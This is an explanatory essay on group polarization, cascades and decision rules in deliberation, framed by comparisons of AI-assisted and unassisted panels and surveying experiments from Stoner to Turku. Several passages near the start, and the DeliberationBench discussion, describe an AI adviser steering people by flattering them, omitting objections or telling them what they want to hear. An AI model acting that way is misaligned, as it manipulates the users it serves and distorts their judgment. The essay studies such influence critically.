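# Group Polarization and Other Errors of Unassisted Deliberation in Comparisons with AI-Assisted Groups

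## What can a gap between AI-assisted and unassisted groups mean?

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh arguments and evidence before they settle on a view. Citizens' panels, juries and committees have traditionally deliberated with only human help. Language models can now act as advisers that supply facts, ask questions, summarize what members have said or recommend an answer. To learn how such an adviser affects people's conclusions, researchers compare groups that have one (AI-assisted) with groups that don't (unassisted).

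Suppose a city convenes two panels of fifty residents to consider whether the law should let people sell a kidney. The organizers draw both panels at random from the same list and give them the same briefing and the same two days to deliberate. Before and after, each member marks a position from 0 (forbid all sales) to 1 (allow them freely), with 0.5 as neutral. One panel can consult an AI adviser at any time. Both panels start at an average of 0.40, mildly against sales. The unassisted panel ends at 0.25, firmly against, and the AI-assisted panel ends at 0.55, slightly in favour.

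The gap between the panels is 0.30 because each moved 0.15 from the common starting point, in opposite directions. The unassisted panel had no adviser, so the adviser's persuasion of the other panel can't explain the whole gap.

In one small version of this case, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2025) had 217 university students discuss a moral dilemma about a self-driving car in groups of three. Some groups had only people, some had a supportive AI teammate, and some had a contrarian one.

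### Why compare with a group that has no AI?

The worry behind such comparisons is that AI systems have become very good at changing minds. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, described four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The result concerns how far people move and leaves open whether they move for good reasons, since an adviser that explains a complicated policy well will also change minds.

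We therefore need a standard for telling welcome influence from unwelcome influence, but people who disagree about kidneys will also disagree about which way an adviser should push. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed judging the process instead. Their standard is the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated small groups, questions competing experts and answers the survey again. If conversations with an AI shift opinion much as these polls do, that is some reassurance about the AI. If the two shift opinion in opposite directions, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call the result "concerning" in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

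The same need for a check arises in proposals for a far longer deliberation. In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a "long reflection" that would begin once humanity has cut the risk of its own extinction to almost nothing. Perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value before committing civilization to one course. MacAskill proposes this because earlier generations confidently held moral views that now look abominable, and the present generation probably does too. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar proposal in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes in *For A Deep Reflection*. In a 2018 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill wanted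 AI systems to supply moral arguments while people kept the judgment of right and wrong, or gave it up only gradually. He said that simply telling the machines to work out what is right and do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, disagrees and would hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs once they are aligned and well tested. Under MacAskill's arrangement, people could make the final judgment and still have their conclusions determined by which arguments the AIs chose to present. Groups that reflect without AI would give some idea of what people conclude when no AI chooses the arguments. The question need not wait until humanity is safe from extinction, since critics whose case is summarized in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* object that reaching such safety would itself require large, irreversible decisions.

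### What could have caused the gap?

At least five things could lie behind the difference between the two kidney panels, and several of them could be at work together.

The adviser may have steered its panel. Steering here means influencing people toward a conclusion by means other than reasons they would endorse on full consideration. The adviser might have flattered members who leaned toward its view, or left out the best objection to a market in organs. An adviser can steer people without planning to. *Disempowerment patterns*, a study of real conversations by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. An AI that confirms the suspicion without question may leave the user with a less accurate picture of the relationship.

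Or the adviser may have been useful. It may have told its panel how donors fare ten years after the operation, which nobody in either room knew, and members may have changed their minds because the fact mattered to them. Hewitt and colleagues count this kind of influence as beneficial. In that case, the unassisted panel reached a different conclusion because it knew less, and its members may have reasoned well from what they had.

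A third possibility is that the unassisted panel's own discussion led it astray. It may have moved from 0.40 to 0.25 more because members wanted to fit in, or because of who spoke first, than because of any argument. The two panels are matched, so the AI-assisted panel was open to the same errors, and errors that both panels make equally leave no gap. Group error can therefore explain the difference only if the adviser reduced it in the assisted panel, perhaps by asking a quiet member to speak or by raising an argument that everyone had skipped. An AI can do some of this without offering any facts or opinions about kidneys. Help that is limited to how a group talks is called process-only assistance.

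Both panels may also have erred. The members of the AI-assisted panel still talked to each other, and an adviser that corrects one mistake can introduce another. If the panels erred in opposite directions, the gap between them is larger than either panel's error. If they erred in the same direction, the gap may be small or absent, so a close match with an unassisted group does not rule out errors by the adviser.

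Finally, the gap may be due to chance. The members did not answer independently, because they had spent two days talking to each other, and one forceful nurse could have persuaded the other forty-nine. If they had answered independently, and individual views had a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of fifty people would have a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/50), or 0.06. A gap of 0.30 is five times that and would be unlikely to arise by chance. In the extreme case, though, each panel is a single observation, and the city has only two observations to compare.

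Researchers deal with this by running many groups. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an experiment from Google DeepMind and MIT, used 391 groups of three people and treated the group as the unit of analysis for its main result. Large samples leave some of the problem in place. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark rests on the assumption that a different random sample of the public would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way.

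### Why is the unassisted group not a measure of truth?

A confound is a difference between two groups, other than the one under study, that could also explain a difference in their results. If the city had let the AI-assisted panel meet for three days and the other panel for two, the extra day would be a confound, because nobody could tell whether the extra day or the adviser had changed opinions.

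Li and colleagues' experiment shows how researchers can remove a confound by design. They tested whether a chatbot that asks people neutral questions about their own views improves the group discussion that follows. If they had compared these groups with groups that started talking immediately, any difference could have come from the time spent thinking or from the later start. So participants spent seven minutes either using the chatbot, answering written questions that covered the same ground without AI, or watching a video on an unrelated subject. The video controlled for the delay, and the written questions controlled for the thinking. Discussion after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of quality than discussion after the video, and 0.27 higher than discussion after the written questions. Most of the benefit therefore cannot come from delay or from good questions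 alone. But the index rates how well people justify their views and how they treat opposing ones, so a higher score is not evidence that a group reached a better conclusion.

Hewitt and colleagues' comparison is much harder to interpret in this respect. They had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals one to one with AI models, for about ten minutes on average, and compared the shifts in opinion with those from four Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023. On average, the two sets of shifts were positively related. But on questions of US politics, measured from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of views rose by 0.11 after the AI conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was not clearly larger than in a control group that chatted with an AI about travel. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which is plausible.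 People in the polls may also have drawn together partly because they were sitting in a group and disliked disagreement, which would explain some of the difference. The two settings also differed in the year, the recruitment, the briefing material and the presence of other people, any of which could have affected the results.

Random assignment and equal conditions would remove most of these confounds. The kidney panels have both, so if the city ran enough of them, it could establish that the adviser caused the gap, but not how. The adviser could have steered the group, informed it or protected it from its own mistakes, and the gap would include any of these effects. If the city wants to conclude that the adviser steered the group, informing and protecting are still confounds, even in a perfectly run experiment.

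The unassisted panel provides a comparison with the conclusions similar people reached without AI, which may themselves be foolish. Hewitt and colleagues accept that their own standard has this limitation. Experts have to choose what goes into a poll's briefing material, and nobody can make that choice neutrally. An AI might also inform people better than a poll does and so move them in the opposite direction, and the researchers think penalizing a model for that would be a mistake. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time.

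### What would count as the right conclusion?

To call either panel mistaken, one needs some idea of what its members should have concluded. The political scientists Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, supply one in the full-consideration attitude, the view a person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection on it. They treat it as the view that best fits the person's own values and interests. On a scale from 0 to 1, if A is the attitude someone holds and A* is their full-consideration attitude, the appropriateness of the attitude is

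α = 1 − |A − A*|

so that it equals 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they stand at opposite ends.

Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody ever observes A*. They need it only as a "conceptual touchstone", and the kidney panels show why. If the members of either panel would average 0.55 on full consideration, the AI-assisted panel got it right and the whole gap is the unassisted panel's error. If they would average 0.25, the whole gap is the AI-assisted panel's error. If they would average 0.40, where everyone began, discussion moved both panels equally far from a sound position. The data are identical in all three cases. Without the idea of a full-consideration attitude, there would be no way to state how the cases differ, and "error" would mean only "disagreement with the other panel".

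The idea suits moral questions because it does not assume that a moral truth exists. Two members of the same panel can have different full-consideration attitudes if their values differ. But it does assume that each person has such an attitude, which is open to doubt. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill was asked about a related scheme for idealizing people's preferences, and he called his own preferences incomplete and almost certainly cyclical (someone with cyclical preferences might rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X). It is hard to say what such a person would conclude after unlimited reflection, and the conclusion might depend on which argument they considered first. So for some people on some questions, A* may be a range of positions, and a small gap between two panels could fall within that range.

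Steering is also separate from nearness to the full-consideration attitude, because it concerns how people reached their view. Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that a model could move users in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. A panel that reaches 0.55 this way has been steered, even if it would also have reached exactly 0.55 after full consideration.

Discussion among people can fail in the same way. Luskin and colleagues distinguish attitude change that comes from weighing the merits, where people consider arguments and evidence with an open mind, from change that comes from social dynamics, such as seeking approval, avoiding disagreement and giving way to whoever is more assertive. A member who changes their mind to fit in with the group has no better reason for doing so than one who changes it because an adviser flattered them.

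Three failures of this kind are the most common explanations of what unassisted groups do. In group polarization, a group's average view moves further toward the side it already favoured after discussion. The unassisted kidney panel's move from 0.40 to 0.25 fits this description, though whether it was an error depends on why the members changed their views. Groups may also do badly on a hidden profile, a task whose best answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone, because the one person who knows something important never mentions it or is ignored. In a cascade, people follow earlier choices and stop revealing what they themselves know or think, so the agreement of fifty people may rest on the opinions of the first two or three to speak.

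## Why do groups become more extreme when they talk?

In group polarization, a single group's average view moves further toward the side it already favoured. People usually call a country polarized when its citizens have split into two distant camps. The legal scholar Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble*, calls the term "group polarization" "somewhat misleading" because the members usually draw closer together as they move, and none of them move to the opposite pole.

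Polarization within groups can still widen the gap between them. Suppose a group of nurses starts at 0.45 on the kidney scale, slightly against sales, and a group of economists starts at 0.55, slightly in favour. If the members of each group talk only to each other, the nurses may end at 0.30 and the economists at 0.70. Each group has polarized by 0.15, and the distance between them has grown from 0.10 to 0.40. Liberal and conservative groups moved apart in roughly this way in an experiment in Colorado.

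### How large is a shift?

On a scale from 0 to 1, Luskin and colleagues measure the polarization of a group as

P = (mean after − mean before) × side

where side is +1 if the group's average starts above 0.5 and −1 if it starts below. For the unassisted kidney panel, P is (0.25 − 0.40) × (−1), or +0.15. For the AI-assisted panel, it is (0.55 − 0.40) × (−1), or −0.15. Luskin and colleagues call a negative value moderation, even when the group has crossed the midpoint and ended on the other side.

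P depends on where a group begins. A group that starts at 0.10 can polarize by at most 0.10, because the scale ends at 0, but it could moderate by as much as 0.90. Near the midpoint, a small change in the starting position can reverse the sign of P. A group that goes from 0.51 to 0.55 has polarized by 0.04, while one that goes from 0.49 to 0.55 has moderated by 0.06, and a single careless answer on the first questionnaire could account for the different starting positions.

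Homogenization, the fall in the spread of views, needs its own measure:

H = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

Suppose five people hold positions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20. After discussion, their positions are 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The group has polarized by 0.15 (P) and homogenized by 0.13 (H). Either can happen alone. If all five had settled on 0.40, H would be 0.20 and P would be zero. If each had moved down by exactly 0.10, P would be 0.10 and H would be zero.

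Simple conformity can't explain group polarization, because people who only wanted to agree with each other could settle on their starting average, leaving it unchanged.

"Extreme" in this research means close to the end of the researcher's scale. Sunstein points out that the wording of the scale can matter a great deal. For example, the same person may be at quite different distances from the end when asked about "quotas" and when asked about remedial steps for disadvantaged groups. A high P is therefore no evidence that a group holds views most people would call extreme.

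### How did psychologists find the effect?

Studies by Floyd Allport and others in the 1920s and 1930s had suggested that people judge more moderately in groups than alone, so psychologists expected a group's decision to fall somewhere near the average of its members' views. James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, found otherwise in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961). He gave male graduate students of industrial management a series of written dilemmas. In a typical dilemma from this line of research, a new company that may fail offers better pay to Mr. A, an engineer with a secure job and a modest salary. The reader must mark the lowest chance of the company's survival at which Mr. A should accept: 1 in 10, 3 in 10, 5 in 10, 7 in 10 or 9 in 10, or advise him to refuse at any odds. A lower number means a greater willingness to take risks.

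The students answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas and agreed on an answer as a group. In 12 of the 13 groups, the decisions were generally riskier than the median member had favoured beforehand. The students' private opinions moved in the same direction. Other researchers soon repeated the result with groups of men and groups of women, and called it the risky shift. In some studies the change in private opinion was still present two to six weeks later, so politeness is unlikely to explain it.

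In 1964, Wallach, Kogan and Bem proposed that groups take more risks because their members share responsibility for a bad outcome. But shared responsibility would not explain why some dilemmas reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether a couple should marry or whether someone with severe abdominal pain should board a plane. Stoner took up the problem in a doctoral thesis, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts*, and in a 1968 article. The article found that groups grew riskier on dilemmas where people normally favour risk and more careful where people normally favour caution. The original data had already shown signs of this pattern. According to Sunstein, the largest shifts toward risk came on questions where the students had strongly favoured risk before they spoke, while answers that started near the middle of the scale hardly moved.

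Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni then ran an experiment that did not involve risk. In *The group as a polarizer of attitudes* (1969), they asked small groups of French secondary-school students how far they agreed with statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans. The students answered alone, agreed on an answer to each statement as a group, and then answered alone again. They began mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly critical of Americans, and both attitudes became stronger. The risky shift now looked like one case of a more general effect, which Moscovici and Zavalloni named group polarization. According to an EBSCO overview, they also concluded that polarization is likely when a subject involves people personally. That may be why earlier experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines, had found conformity instead.

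Later studies found the same pattern in judgments of guilt, architecture, political leaders and the attractiveness of people in photographs. In one study that Sunstein describes, David Myers and George Bishop asked white participants whether white racism was responsible for the conditions of African Americans in American cities. After discussion, groups inclined to racial prejudice gave more negative answers, and groups without that inclination gave more positive ones. Because the groups moved in opposite directions on the same question, a general pull toward one answer could not explain both results.

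### Persuasive arguments

One explanation is that groups become more extreme because their members hear new arguments. Each person's private view rests on the arguments they happen to remember, and nobody remembers them all. If most members lean toward allowing kidney sales, most of the arguments they raise will favour sales. Members who already lean that way hear new arguments, mostly for their own view, and come to hold it more strongly. Sunstein calls this the effect of a limited "argument pool".

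Suppose three people each know two arguments for allowing sales and one against, and no two of them know the same argument. Alone, each counts 2 to 1 in favour. After they share their arguments, all three count 6 to 3. Whether their views change depends on how they weigh the arguments. Someone who goes by the difference has a reason to become more favourable, because the lead has grown from one argument to three, but someone who goes by the ratio does not, because 6 to 3 is the same as 2 to 1.

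Either way of weighing can be sensible. Suppose each argument is a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds on its side. A lead of one argument then gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67, and a lead of three gives 8 to 1, or 0.89, so pooling should move these people a long way. But someone might instead treat the arguments they know as a sample of everything that could be said about kidney sales. Two favourable arguments out of three and six out of nine both suggest that two thirds of the case favours sales, so the larger sample should make them more certain of that proportion without changing it.

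The result also depends on which arguments the three people have in common.

| Arguments all three already share | Pool after discussion (for–against) | Lead of the arguments in favour | Share of arguments in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6–3 | from 1 to 3 | stays at 67% |
| The one against | 6–1 | from 1 to 5 | from 67% to 86% |
| The two in favour | 2–3 | from 1 to −1 | from 67% to 40% |
| All of them | 2–1 | stays at 1 | stays at 67% |

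If members share the two arguments in favour and each has a different argument against, full discussion should turn the group against sales, even though every member arrived in favour. A shared lean therefore doesn't produce polarization unless the arguments members don't yet share mostly support the favoured side and somebody mentions them. If everyone already knows every argument, talking should change nothing, which fits the observation that people rarely move on familiar, long-debated issues. This may also help explain why Deliberative Polls, whose briefing material gives everyone arguments on both sides, don't routinely show polarization.

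### Social comparison

People also care how they look to others and to themselves. In Stoner's dilemmas, a student might admire boldness in a young engineer's career and think of himself as a little bolder than most. He can't check this until the group talks and he learns where the others stand. If his answer is no bolder than average, he can choose a riskier one so that he can still see himself as bold. When several members do this, the average moves toward whatever the group admires.

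Suppose three members of the kidney panel start at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Each thinks other people average about 0.55 and likes to be more open-minded about markets than they are. The members then learn that the real average is 0.65. If the two lower members move up to 0.70, the group has polarized by 0.05 even though no one has given a reason.

Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt tested this in 1967 by letting people see each other's positions without discussing them. Exposure alone produced a substantial shift toward risk, about half as large as the shift from discussion. Sunstein objects to crediting that half to social comparison and the rest to arguments, because another person's position is itself information. If four sensible people would accept worse odds than I would, they may know something I don't, and I could move toward them without caring about my image.

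Sunstein also raises a possibility that combines the two explanations. People who answer alone may understate their real view because they are afraid of seeming extreme. When others express the same view, the fear goes away and they report what they thought all along. In that case, the first questionnaire was less accurate than the second, and part of the measured shift is not a change of mind. Sunstein knew of no direct test of this in 2000.

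### Self-categorization

Another explanation, which John Turner and colleagues call self-categorization, is that people who care about belonging to a group form an idea of its typical member and adjust their own views to match. The typical member is the person who differs least from the rest of the group and most from outsiders, so the presence of an opposing group can push the typical view away from the group's average.

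We can measure how typical a member is by dividing their average distance from the outsiders by their average distance from the other insiders. The member with the highest score is the most typical. For example, suppose a group has members at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, averaging 0.65, and the members of a rival group all stand at 0.4. The member at 0.6 scores 1.5, the member at 0.7 scores 2.25 and the member at 0.8 scores 2.0. The group therefore sees 0.7 as its typical position, and if everyone conforms to it, the group polarizes by 0.05. If the rivals stand at 0.9 instead, the member at 0.6 scores highest, and the same four people should become more moderate.

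On this account, members conform to an imagined standard that may be more extreme than the group's average. Michael Hogg, Turner and Graham Davidson reported support for it in a 1990 experiment with risky, neutral and cautious dilemmas. The account also fits the broader finding that groups shift further when their members feel a shared identity. Sunstein expects less polarization in a group whose members think of themselves as "people" than in one whose members think of themselves as "Republicans", even if both start with the same opinions.

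### Which explanation fits the evidence best?

Studying most ordinary groups can't distinguish between the three explanations, because all three predict the same shift when everyone leans the same way. Researchers have to create situations in which the predictions differ. They can show people positions without arguments, as Teger and Pruitt did, or arguments without positions. They can also keep a group's members and arguments constant and change only the rival group, which should affect the shift if self-categorization explains it but make little difference if persuasive arguments do.

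*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which each group contained two subgroups of similar size on opposite sides of an issue. The subgroups should move further apart if people try to outdo their own side, but closer together if people respond to new arguments, since each side hears points it had not considered. The subgroups moved strongly toward each other. The usual polarization of the whole group also appeared, but it was small by comparison.

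This counts against a theory in which people mainly compete to be good members of their own side. It is weaker evidence that arguments persuade people, because people who dislike disagreement would also converge. A related study, which Sunstein summarizes, provides stronger evidence for persuasion. Opposed subgroups converged most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies, less on matters of taste, and least on well-known controversies such as capital punishment. A wish for harmony would not obviously produce that order, but persuasion could, because people have probably already heard most of the arguments about capital punishment.

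Psychologists disagreed about the cause through the 1970s. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron wrote in 1977 that social comparison motivates people to shift their positions and that arguments make the shift easier. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone were an adequate explanation.

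In 1986 Daniel Isenberg combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and found support for both explanations. The average correlation with polarization was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures don't show what share of polarization each one causes. They also depend on how strongly each experimenter varied the arguments or the comparison, so an experiment that gives people many new arguments will produce a large effect from arguments. Results may differ in real groups and on other tasks. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui, for example, studied teams deciding how much money to give away and found support for social influence but none for persuasive arguments.

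People in groups may become more extreme partly by repeating their own views, even without influence from others. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often that member heard others speak about it. Members who repeatedly expressed their own view became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. This complicates comparisons with AI-assisted groups, because an AI adviser that keeps asking members to restate their views could make them more extreme without supplying an argument, while one that does most of the talking could make them less extreme.

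### Why did mock juries raise their awards?

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, beyond compensation for the harm. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) assembled over 500 mock juries from more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service and compared the jurors' individual judgments with the verdicts they reached together.

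When the jurors rated how severely to punish the defendant, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is group polarization as Moscovici and Zavalloni described it. But the jury's dollar award was systematically higher than the one its median juror had favoured beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues call this a severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants a larger sum can appeal to the injury and the company's wealth, while a juror who wants a smaller sum may sound as if they are excusing the defendant.

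After deliberation, the ratings moved in the direction each jury already leaned, while the dollar awards generally rose. Whether a group appears to have polarized can therefore depend on which scale is used. Individual awards were already erratic, and deliberation made the awards more erratic.

### Can a group's choice shift if nobody changes their mind?

A jury has to return one verdict, and the way it combines its members' opinions can shift the result even if no juror changes their mind. Suppose six jurors favour awards of $0.2, $0.5, $0.9, $1.1, $2.3 and $4.0 million. The median is $1.0 million, but the average is $1.5 million because one juror wants a very large sum. If they award the average, the verdict is 50% higher than the median. A shift that researchers measure against the median can therefore reflect averaging as well as persuasion.

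*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* calls this component aggregation, the direct effect of a procedure on the decision, without communication or any change in an individual. Sunstein uses "choice shift" for a change in the group's decision and "group polarization" only for a change in its members' private views.

A group's decision rule can shift its advice in either direction. Suppose five people advise Mr. A, the engineer, and the lowest odds they would accept are 3, 3, 3, 7 and 9 in 10, an average of 5 in 10. Under majority rule, the three bolder members lead the group to advise the move at 3 in 10, which looks like a risky shift. If any member can veto the move, the group advises it only at 9 in 10, which looks like a cautious shift. Unanimity can also favour an extreme when the members with the most extreme views are the most confident and the least willing to give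 way.

Groups without a formal decision rule may behave as if they had one. In *How individual preferences get aggregated in groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2013) let people deliberate freely before their group chose between lotteries or decided how to return a gift. In both tasks, the median member had a significant impact on the group's choice. The five advisers would again settle on 3 in 10 if they followed their median member. But decision rules can't explain all of Stoner's results, because his students' private opinions moved too.

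An AI can change a group's decision rule without anyone planning it. If one group of advisers votes and an identical group accepts a compromise that an AI drafts at the average of the members' views, the first will recommend 3 in 10 and the second 5 in 10, entirely because of the difference in procedure. Researchers can detect this by asking each member for a private view before and after the discussion and applying the same voting rule to both sets of answers.

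## Do like-minded groups always polarize?

Most of the groups that became more extreme in the early experiments had members who leaned the same way before discussion. Sunstein (1999) generalized this into a prediction about deliberating groups in *The Law of Group Polarization*. For example, professors who lean toward affirmative action would leave a meeting more committed to it, and Republicans who lean toward impeaching a president would leave more determined to impeach.

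Sunstein's practical worry is enclave deliberation, in which people who share a view or a social position talk mainly to each other. If nobody in the group disagrees, members may lead each other into error and mistake their agreement for evidence. Sunstein (2009) later wrote that a good way to create a cult is to separate its members from the rest of society, either physically or by making them suspicious of outsiders. Members then discount whatever outsiders tell them, and nothing stops the group from becoming more extreme.

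Sunstein cites evidence from a working institution, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied how often its judges accepted a government agency's interpretation of a law, which the doctrine of the time required them to do if the interpretation was reasonable. When a panel's majority had political reasons to oppose the agency, the panel accepted the agency's interpretation 62% of the time if presidents of both parties had appointed its judges, but only 33% of the time if presidents of one party had appointed them all.

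Sunstein admits that this is "no smoking gun". A lone judge from the other party might restrain two colleagues by threatening to write a dissent, even if like-minded judges never make each other more extreme. The rest of the data also fit polarization poorly. When the judges had political reasons to support the agency, polarization would have led one-party panels to accept its interpretation more often than mixed panels did, but they accepted it less often (71% against 86%).

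### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) describe a more direct test with 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Residents of the two cities met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They had no briefing material, discussion rules or moderator.

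The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, which widened the division between the two cities, as Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie reported in a working paper with the same title. Views within the groups also became more alike. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, add that the same happened to opinions people stated anonymously, which makes it less likely that they were only performing for their neighbours.

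The experiment was small, with 63 people in only about ten groups of six. It also had no control group of people who gave their opinions twice without a discussion in between, so some participants might have become more extreme just from thinking about civil unions or repeating their own view. And because the researchers formed no mixed groups, they could not compare like-minded discussion with discussion in general. The results show that like-minded groups can polarize on real political issues, but not how much of the movement came from everyone agreeing.

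### Opponents of immigration who became less opposed

In 2012, political scientists in Finland ran an experiment with both comparisons that the Colorado study lacked. They sent 14 questions about immigration to a random sample of adults in the region of Turku and scored the answers from 0 to 14, with 14 the most favourable to immigration. They excluded people near the middle and invited 366 volunteers from the two sides, of whom 207 came. Within each side, they randomly assigned people to like-minded groups or to mixed groups of four opponents and four supporters. There were five groups of opponents, ten groups of supporters and eleven mixed groups. Another 369 people only filled in the surveys.

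The participants heard a short briefing on basic facts, which left out contested matters such as crime statistics. They then talked for just over three hours, with instructions to give reasons, respect each other and stay open to other views. A trained moderator stepped in only if somebody dominated the discussion or dropped out of it.

Like-minded opponents became less hostile to immigration, whereas Sunstein's law predicts that they would become more hostile. Their average score rose by 0.67 from 5.05, and three weeks later it had reached 6.15. Opponents in mixed groups moved further, from 4.33 to 6.12. Like-minded supporters became slightly more favourable, which was the only polarization in the experiment, and supporters in mixed groups hardly changed. Three weeks after the event, 11 of the 42 opponents in like-minded groups had become supporters, compared with 13 of the 44 in mixed groups.

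However, the control group, which had no discussion, changed too. Its opponents' scores rose by 0.49, and its supporters' scores fell by 0.51. Some of them may have read about immigration after the first survey. Part of the change is probably regression to the mean. When researchers select people for strong answers, they include some whose answers were stronger than usual that day, and those people tend to give milder answers the next time.

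Relative to the control group, the like-minded opponents moderated by only 0.18 by the end of the day, and the opponents in mixed groups by 1.30. The comparison is a little unfair because the opponents in mixed groups happened to start with stronger views. The like-minded supporters rose slightly while supporters in the control group fell by 0.51, so relative to the control group they polarized by more than half a point. The Turku results are therefore good evidence that like-minded opponents of immigration need not become more extreme, but they only weakly support the claim that talking to each other moderated their views.

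Compared with people who had no discussion, all four kinds of participant became more favourable to immigration, much as the mock juries' dollar awards generally rose. A general shift toward one side looks like polarization among people who already favour that side and like moderation among everyone else. In Turku, the rules may have caused the shift, since some arguments against immigration are hard to defend to people who ask for reasons. Participants may also have been embarrassed to express hostility to immigrants at a university event. The researchers point out that the surveys were anonymous and that the like-minded opponents kept moving after they went home, both of which count against this second explanation.

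Sunstein also expected enclaves to reinforce factual errors, but this did not happen. The share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%. The increase was about the same in every kind of group and came mostly from questions about facts in the briefing. Among the like-minded supporters, only those who learned little became more extreme.

### Do rules and a moderator prevent polarization?

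Every group in Turku had a briefing, rules and a moderator, so that experiment can't show whether the opponents would have polarized without them. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, tested this by varying how like-minded groups talked. They separated people with positive attitudes to a linguistic minority from people with negative ones, then randomly assigned each person to a group with deliberative norms or to one that talked freely. Some groups met in person and others online. Only the groups that talked freely polarized.

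Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, describe what such norms involve. In 2014, they had 187 Finnish speakers discuss the position of the Swedish language in Finland in like-minded groups. The subject was heated because Finnish-speaking pupils had to study Swedish at school, and 73% of respondents to the recruitment survey thought it should be voluntary. Half of the groups had rules about listening, justifying claims and considering other people's claims. They also had a neutral moderator, who was there to make sure everyone could speak and to encourage members to examine their own arguments and remember that people outside the group might have good reasons to disagree. The other groups had neither rules nor a moderator, and opinions in them became more extreme. The rules and the moderator reduced or prevented this.

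In *The virtues of online deliberation*, Strandberg and Grönlund report a similar result from an online experiment with 110 people. Largely the same team obtained all three findings, on the same subject and in the same country, so they should not count as three separate confirmations. Lindell and colleagues tested the rules and the moderator together, so their results don't show whether a printed list of rules would have been enough. The combination also doesn't always prevent polarization, which still appeared in half of the cases in another set of discussions that followed deliberative norms.

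Even so, the comparison between free and structured discussion is the most useful evidence here on what makes like-minded groups polarize. The groups held similar opinions on the same issue and were randomly assigned to have a moderator or not, yet their results differed. Leaning the same way was therefore not enough to make a group polarize.

### What happens when money is at stake?

People may express a strong opinion in a survey because their answer has no consequences for them. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) had participants make decisions about real money instead. Each person divided ten points, worth €5 in total, between themselves and a local refugee organization. In the first round, everyone decided alone. In the second, groups of three talked in an anonymous chat for up to 15 minutes and then voted on how much each member would keep. In the third,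 everyone decided alone again.

Jachimowicz and Puppe used the first round to form the groups. They classed people who had kept more than six points as selfish, those who had kept exactly six as fair and those who had kept fewer as generous. Of the 216 people in the groups, 84 were in like-minded groups (all selfish or all generous) and 132 were in mixed ones. Some groups used the median of their members' votes, while others had to agree unanimously or nobody would receive anything.

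| Participants | Number | Points kept, alone at first | Points kept, group vote | Points kept, alone again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, in like-minded groups | 48 | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Generous, in like-minded groups | 36 | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Selfish, in mixed groups | 58 | 8.81 | 6.52 | 8.45 |
| Generous, in mixed groups | 50 | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.26 |
| Fair, in mixed groups | 24 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.25 |

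Groups of three selfish people voted to keep almost two points less than their members had kept alone. If they had polarized, they would have voted to keep more. The generous groups also moved toward the middle, but by an amount that could easily be chance. The voting rule made little difference overall, partly because 29 of the 37 groups that could have settled for a median vote agreed unanimously anyway. Among the selfish groups, however, the average vote was 7.6 points when the median decided and 6.8 when the vote had to be unanimous.

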